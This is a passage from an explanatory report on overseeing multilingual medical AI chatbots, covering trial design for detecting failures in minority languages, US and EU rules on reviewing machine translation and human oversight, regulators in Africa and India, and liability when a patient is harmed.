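| Main language | 9,000 | 180 | 117 |
| Minority language | 1,000 | 20 | 40 |
| All patients | 10,000 | 200 | 157 |

The trial would show about a fifth fewer failures, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. That result might lead a health ministry to adopt the tool everywhere, including in districts where nearly everyone speaks the minority language.

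Reporting results by language would expose the problem here, but might not in a smaller trial. With 4,700 patients in each group, as in the Penda trial, the minority-language speakers would have about 9 failures without the tool and 19 with it, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance. The Penda trial's planned subgroup analyses covered patients' age, condition and time of visit, but not their language.

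Outcome evidence also becomes outdated quickly. The trial tested the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and its results appeared in June 2026, when much stronger models were available. Agweyu and colleagues describe the findings as a benchmark for their time.

### Designing a trial to detect language failures

Researchers would first need to record, at enrolment, which language each patient speaks, how well the clinician knows it and whether anyone is interpreting. This takes almost no extra work. They would also decide in advance how much harm in any one language would count against the tool, so that good average results across languages could not outweigh that harm later.

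They would then have to recruit enough speakers of each language. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in failures from 2% to 4%, a trial needs about 1,140 speakers in each group. It needs more if patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. The Penda researchers allowed for this by increasing their sample by half, and the same increase here would bring the figure to about 1,700. If only one patient in ten spoke the language, ordinary recruitment would require 17,000 patients in each group. Recruiting extra patients at clinics where many people speak the language would be much cheaper.

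The people who make follow-up calls to patients also have to speak the patients' language. A caller who speaks only Swahili and English may fail to reach the patients the system served worst, or may misunderstand their answers. The Penda trial lost only about 1% of patients to follow-up, but it had excluded people who were unwilling or unable to take the calls.

To find out why treatment failed, a trial needs recordings of what patients said. Bilingual reviewers could then listen to the consultations where treatment failed and look for misunderstandings. The Penda trial had 196 treatment failures and a median consultation time of 11 minutes, so listening to all of those consultations would have taken about 36 hours. The reviewers should also hear an equal number of consultations that went well, without knowing which are which, because a misunderstanding that is just as common among patients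 who recovered probably didn't cause the failures.

For a sample of patients, a clinician who speaks their language could also repeat the consultation, as the physicians did in Kano, before reading any notes. This would reveal lost symptoms without waiting for anyone to come to harm.

A programme can update its model without starting again. At Penda, AI Consult can run in a "shadow mode", which logs the model's advice without showing it to the officer. A programme could run a new model this way alongside the old one and ask bilingual clinicians to review the cases where their advice differs and a sample of those where it matches.

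A text service for pregnant women could use the same backwards search without a trial. Hospitals would identify women admitted with severe pre-eclampsia and, with their consent, a bilingual clinician would read their messages to the service from the days before admission and its replies. Each case takes minutes to read and is far more likely to contain a missed emergency than a randomly chosen message. The search would miss women who never reached a hospital, so someone would have to ask in the villages, in the local language, about deaths among them.

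## What laws and health authorities require of overseers

In the United States, federal regulation requires a qualified human translator to review certain machine translations. The regulation falls under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The European Union has passed a broader duty of human oversight, but it does not apply yet. The World Health Organization (WHO) offers advice that does not bind governments.

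### The American translation rule

The wording is in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, part of the US government's online edition of its regulations. A translator has to review a machine translation if any one of these conditions holds:

- the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care
- accuracy is essential
- the source text contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

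Nearly all personal medical advice would meet at least one of them.

eCFR's *Definitions* sets out who counts as a qualified translator. She must have demonstrated that she can write and understand both languages, must be able to translate specialised vocabulary accurately and impartially, and must keep to professional ethics. An English-speaking doctor with a back-translation does not qualify. Nor does a bilingual receptionist who merely says she is fluent, as HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a letter from the federal health department (HHS), points out. But the translator needs no medical training, so the rule guards against wrong wording and does little about wrong medicine.

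The duty applies to organisations that receive federal health money, such as hospitals, state health departments and non-profits with HHS grants. It does not apply to a company that sells a chatbot directly to patients and takes no such money, although a hospital that adopts the same chatbot is still covered.

During HHS's consultation on the rule, some commenters wanted a human to check every machine translation, while insurers and others saw machine translation as a way to cut costs. One commenter said a state website had translated "the vaccine is not required" into Spanish as "the vaccine is not necessary". The HHS Office for Civil Rights (2024) settled on the three conditions because the technology still carried "significant potential for error". It also allowed for emergencies, so an ambulance worker with no other language help may use machine translation while someone finds an interpreter,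 but a qualified translator must check the translation as soon as practicable.

That allowance appears in the department's explanation and its letter, but not in the text of the rule. A hospital might rely on it when its chatbot answers the woman with the headache at two in the morning. If the translator finds at nine that the reply told her to stay at home, someone has to telephone her, and the call may come too late.

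For text that needs no review, HHS recommends warning patients that the translation may contain errors. Such a warning is easy to add, but patients still can't tell which sentences are wrong.

Nobody has defined "critical" precisely. Deeana Jang, a civil rights lawyer whom CHCF interviewed, says this leaves each health system to decide when it needs a human. Some are very cautious, such as Health Plan of San Joaquin, where human translators review every machine draft. Opalite, a company that sells AI interpreting, sorts content into low, medium and high risk and flags only medium and high for human review, so the cutoff for low risk in practice determines how much review takes place.

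### Whether the rule is still in force

The translation paragraph was still in the regulation on 20 July 2026. In October 2025 a federal court struck out the parts of the 2024 rule that dealt with gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists those parts and confirms that the rest of the rule, including the translation paragraph, remains in force. The executive order that made English the official language did not change the duty, according to KFF's *Designating English as the Official Language of the United States*, because an executive order cannot override a statute or a formally adopted regulation. In January 2026 the department withdrew several pieces of civil rights guidance, but the 2024 letter on language is not among those listed in HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Rescission of Office for Civil Rights Documents under Executive Order 14192* (2026).

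In July 2026 HHS announced that it would no longer treat a practice as unlawful under Title VI, an older civil rights law, merely because the practice harms one national group more than another. It will look for intentional discrimination and treat statistical gaps as one kind of evidence. HHS did not mention the translation rule in the announcement, and a hospital that skips a required review still violates a specific requirement. But a hospital whose chatbot simply works much worse in Somali is probably harder to challenge under Title VI than it was a year ago.

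### Answers that nobody translated

The American rule clearly covers a chatbot that drafts its reply in English and then translates it into Somali. If the model writes the reply in Somali from the start, there is no translation to review and no source text to compare it with, so on a plain reading the review duty does not apply.

This gives hospitals a financial incentive to choose the system that is harder to oversee. When a model drafts in English, an English-speaking auditor can check the draft, but the hospital has to pay a translator only if it uses this design.

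The review requirement may cover the patient's message even when it does not cover the reply. If software translates her Somali into English for the model, it is machine-translating text that is often non-literal and critical to her care. HHS writes mainly about documents and urgent conversations, so it is unclear whether the department would require review of her message.

However the model works, a hospital must also take reasonable steps to give patients with limited English meaningful access, and its language help must be accurate. A separate section of the regulation forbids discrimination through tools that support clinical decisions, including discrimination based on national origin, which the regulation defines to include a group's linguistic characteristics. HHS could use these provisions against a hospital whose model gave dangerous answers in Somali, but none of them expressly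 requires the hospital to have a Somali speaker read the answers beforehand.

### Interpreting an output one cannot read

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to build high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output correctly, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

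Neither duty applies yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a law published in July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These systems include software for emergency patient triage. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the rules will apply from 2 August 2028, according to Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* states that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain both duties.

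When the duty applies, what it requires for a foreign-language chatbot will be open to dispute. "Interpret" in Article 14 seems to mean understanding what a result means, such as knowing that a risk score is not a diagnosis. This presupposes that the overseer can read the result. For example, a Swedish clinic might run a chatbot for Somali-speaking patients and have a doctor who knows no Somali check Swedish translations of its replies. If a translation is wrong, she could interpret it correctly and still approve a reply that tells a woman with pre-eclampsia to wait.

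On a strict reading, the clinic needs an overseer who reads Somali, and Article 26's competence requirement supports this. A more lenient reading would let the doctor use aids, since Article 14 refers to interpretation tools. That reading is defensible only if the clinic can show how many dangerous errors its staff catch in Somali with those aids. In the experiment by Ki and colleagues, people using back-translation caught 62% of unsafe Spanish translations, which seems too few to count as correct interpretation.

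WHO's January 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which handle several kinds of input such as text and images, recommends that independent auditors assess those used in health after large-scale release. The published results should show outcomes by type of user, for example by age, race or disability. Language would be a natural addition, and a ministry that follows the guidance could ask for it. The guidance also recommends that governments assign a regulator to assess and approve these models "as resources permit", but many ministries may lack the resources.

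### Regulators where the chatbots run

The Health Products Regulatory Authority regulates medical devices in South Africa, and the Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation regulates them in India. Both countries' legal definitions of a medical device include software, and whether a product qualifies depends on what its maker intends it for, such as diagnosing, preventing or treating disease. The corresponding regulators are the Pharmacy and Poisons Board in Kenya and the Food and Drugs Authority in Rwanda.

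A definition based on intention leaves room for argument about whether a chatbot is a medical device. The Indian maternal-health assistant that Jha and colleagues describe does not diagnose or prescribe, so its makers could present it as a source of information. But it also classifies a woman's symptoms as an emergency or not, which looks a lot like a medical purpose. If a product falls outside device law, the health ministry or funder that pays for it can still write the same requirements into the contract.

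The South African and Indian definitions do not mention the language a product works in. An agency may still ask for results by language when it assesses an application, so an overseer should find out whether it did before relying on an approval. The useful details are which languages the developer tested, how many real messages it used in each, and how many emergencies the system missed.

A lack of language skills limits agencies more than a lack of legal powers. South Africa has 12 official languages, including sign language, and India's constitution lists 22. No agency can employ medically competent readers for every language, so it must borrow readers from hospitals and universities or accept the developer's own figures.

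### Who is answerable when a patient is harmed

Suppose the chatbot's English reply is correct, but the Hausa translation tells the woman with the headache to wait, and she stays at home and has a seizure. The company that built the chatbot may blame the supplier of the translation software. The programme may point to the clinician who approved the English log, who will truthfully say that it was correct. If the ministry endorsed the service, it relied on all of them. Briva-Iglesias warns that language software can shift responsibility between clinicians, translators and health systems in this way while making errors harder to trace.

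A clinician at Aliados Health, a network of 14 Californian community health centres, stated the usual principle: "If you sign it, it's your responsibility." This works when clinicians can read the note they are signing. But it would also make a clinician responsible for a Hausa reply she could not check, and a sensible clinician would refuse to sign one. It would be fairer to make her responsible for the medical content of the English version and to name someone else as responsible for the Hausa. Aliados is setting up a committee to vet vendors and clarify such liability before its clinics adopt AI translation.

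The programme seems the best party to answer to the patient first. It chose to offer the service in Hausa, it knows whether anyone tested it, and the patient can find it. Its contract can let it recover any compensation it pays from the developer if the software was at fault. But a small charity could not pay much, so a funder that encourages it to launch in ten languages should make sure it has insurance.

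Some laws also allow a claim against the developer. South Africa's Consumer Protection Act makes producers and suppliers liable for harm from defective goods without proof of negligence, and its definition of goods includes software. It is unclear whether a court would apply the Act to a free WhatsApp service. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive also covers software, and member states must adopt it into national law by 9 December 2026.

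To prove any of these claims, the patient or her family would have to show what she wrote, what she received and which version of the software produced it. Someone reading a log that holds only the English text would see no sign that anything went wrong. Programmes therefore ought to keep the original message, any recording and the reply exactly as the patient received it, and restrict access to them as such private material requires.

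### What authorities could ask for

Separate results for each language are the easiest thing to require of a developer, because a careful one already has them. They would reveal a product that works in Swahili but fails in Fulani. But the developer also chooses the test messages, and choosing easy ones could hide such failures.

A shared test set removes that choice. Nigeria and Niger could assemble one for Hausa, and Kenya and Tanzania one for Swahili, with the regulators sharing the work of finding clinicians. The messages would need to come from both countries, since Hausa speakers borrow words from French in Niger and from English in Nigeria. Danger signs such as a seizure call for urgent care everywhere, but treatment guidelines differ, so some answers would need to be marked separately for each country. The regulators would also have to keep part of the set secret, or developers could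 train their models on it.

Complaints can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. American hospitals must tell patients how to complain to the federal government. They must also announce free language help in at least the 15 languages most common among the state's patients with limited English. The HHS Office for Civil Rights letter applies the 15-language requirement only to the announcement of language help, and patients who speak other languages may not be able to read either notice. A better channel for complaints about a chatbot would be a telephone number where patients leave a voice message in their own language and a person listens to it. If the chatbot's own speech recognition handled the complaints, it could garble them just as it garbled the original question.

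Many patients won't complain, because they don't know the advice was wrong. Midwives and emergency nurses are more likely to notice, and a regulator could ask them to report any patient who arrives late after following a chatbot's advice. These reports can reveal a dangerous fault within days, but not how common it is, since nobody knows how many cases went unreported.

Independent review fills part of that gap. Developers would pay a fee to the regulator, which would pick the sample and hire the reviewers, so that reviewers would not depend on pleasing the developer for their next job. The fee would be modest for a sample in one language. If few people speak the language, though, the developer may already have hired the only clinicians who read it. The regulator would then need to have them disclose that work or look for speakers abroad.

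### The case against strict rules

Each of these requirements adds a cost for every language, however many people speak it. If a proper test costs $50,000, it costs a tenth of a cent per person for a language with 50 million speakers and 50 cents per person for one with 100,000. A developer that must run the same test for every language will launch in widely spoken ones such as Hausa and drop the small ones. Speakers of the small languages would then have no service, or would use a general chatbot that no health authority has checked.

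The American rule defines a translator as someone who writes both English and the patient's language, a requirement that is hard to meet for a language that people mostly speak. The rule lets interpreters work in relay, with one person interpreting into an intermediate language and a second interpreting from it, but it provides no equivalent for written translation. One commenter asked HHS what a clinic should do when it has tried its best and cannot find a qualified interpreter for a rare dialect. The department's reply discussed when relatives may interpret but did not directly answer the question. It did agree that it could take into account how hard it would be for a small rural clinic to find an interpreter at midnight on a Saturday.

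Strict rules can also become outdated as translation software improves. HHS proposed its rule in 2022, and Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’* connected the proposal with a 2021 study of Google Translate in emergency care. Later models have translated some Spanish instructions about as well as professionals, but their Somali translations have remained much worse. The rule requires the same review for both languages, so translators spend time on Spanish texts that may hardly need it.

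This is a reason to let services do less in languages that have been tested less. It does not justify exempting small languages, because their speakers are the most likely to receive a garbled answer. In a language with no test results, an authority could allow a service to send only a few fixed replies that a speaker of the language has checked, and require it to pass every other question to a person. A woman who reported blurred vision in Dagbani would not be able to discuss her headache with the software, but she could still get a correct instruction to go to hospital if the software recognised what she had said.
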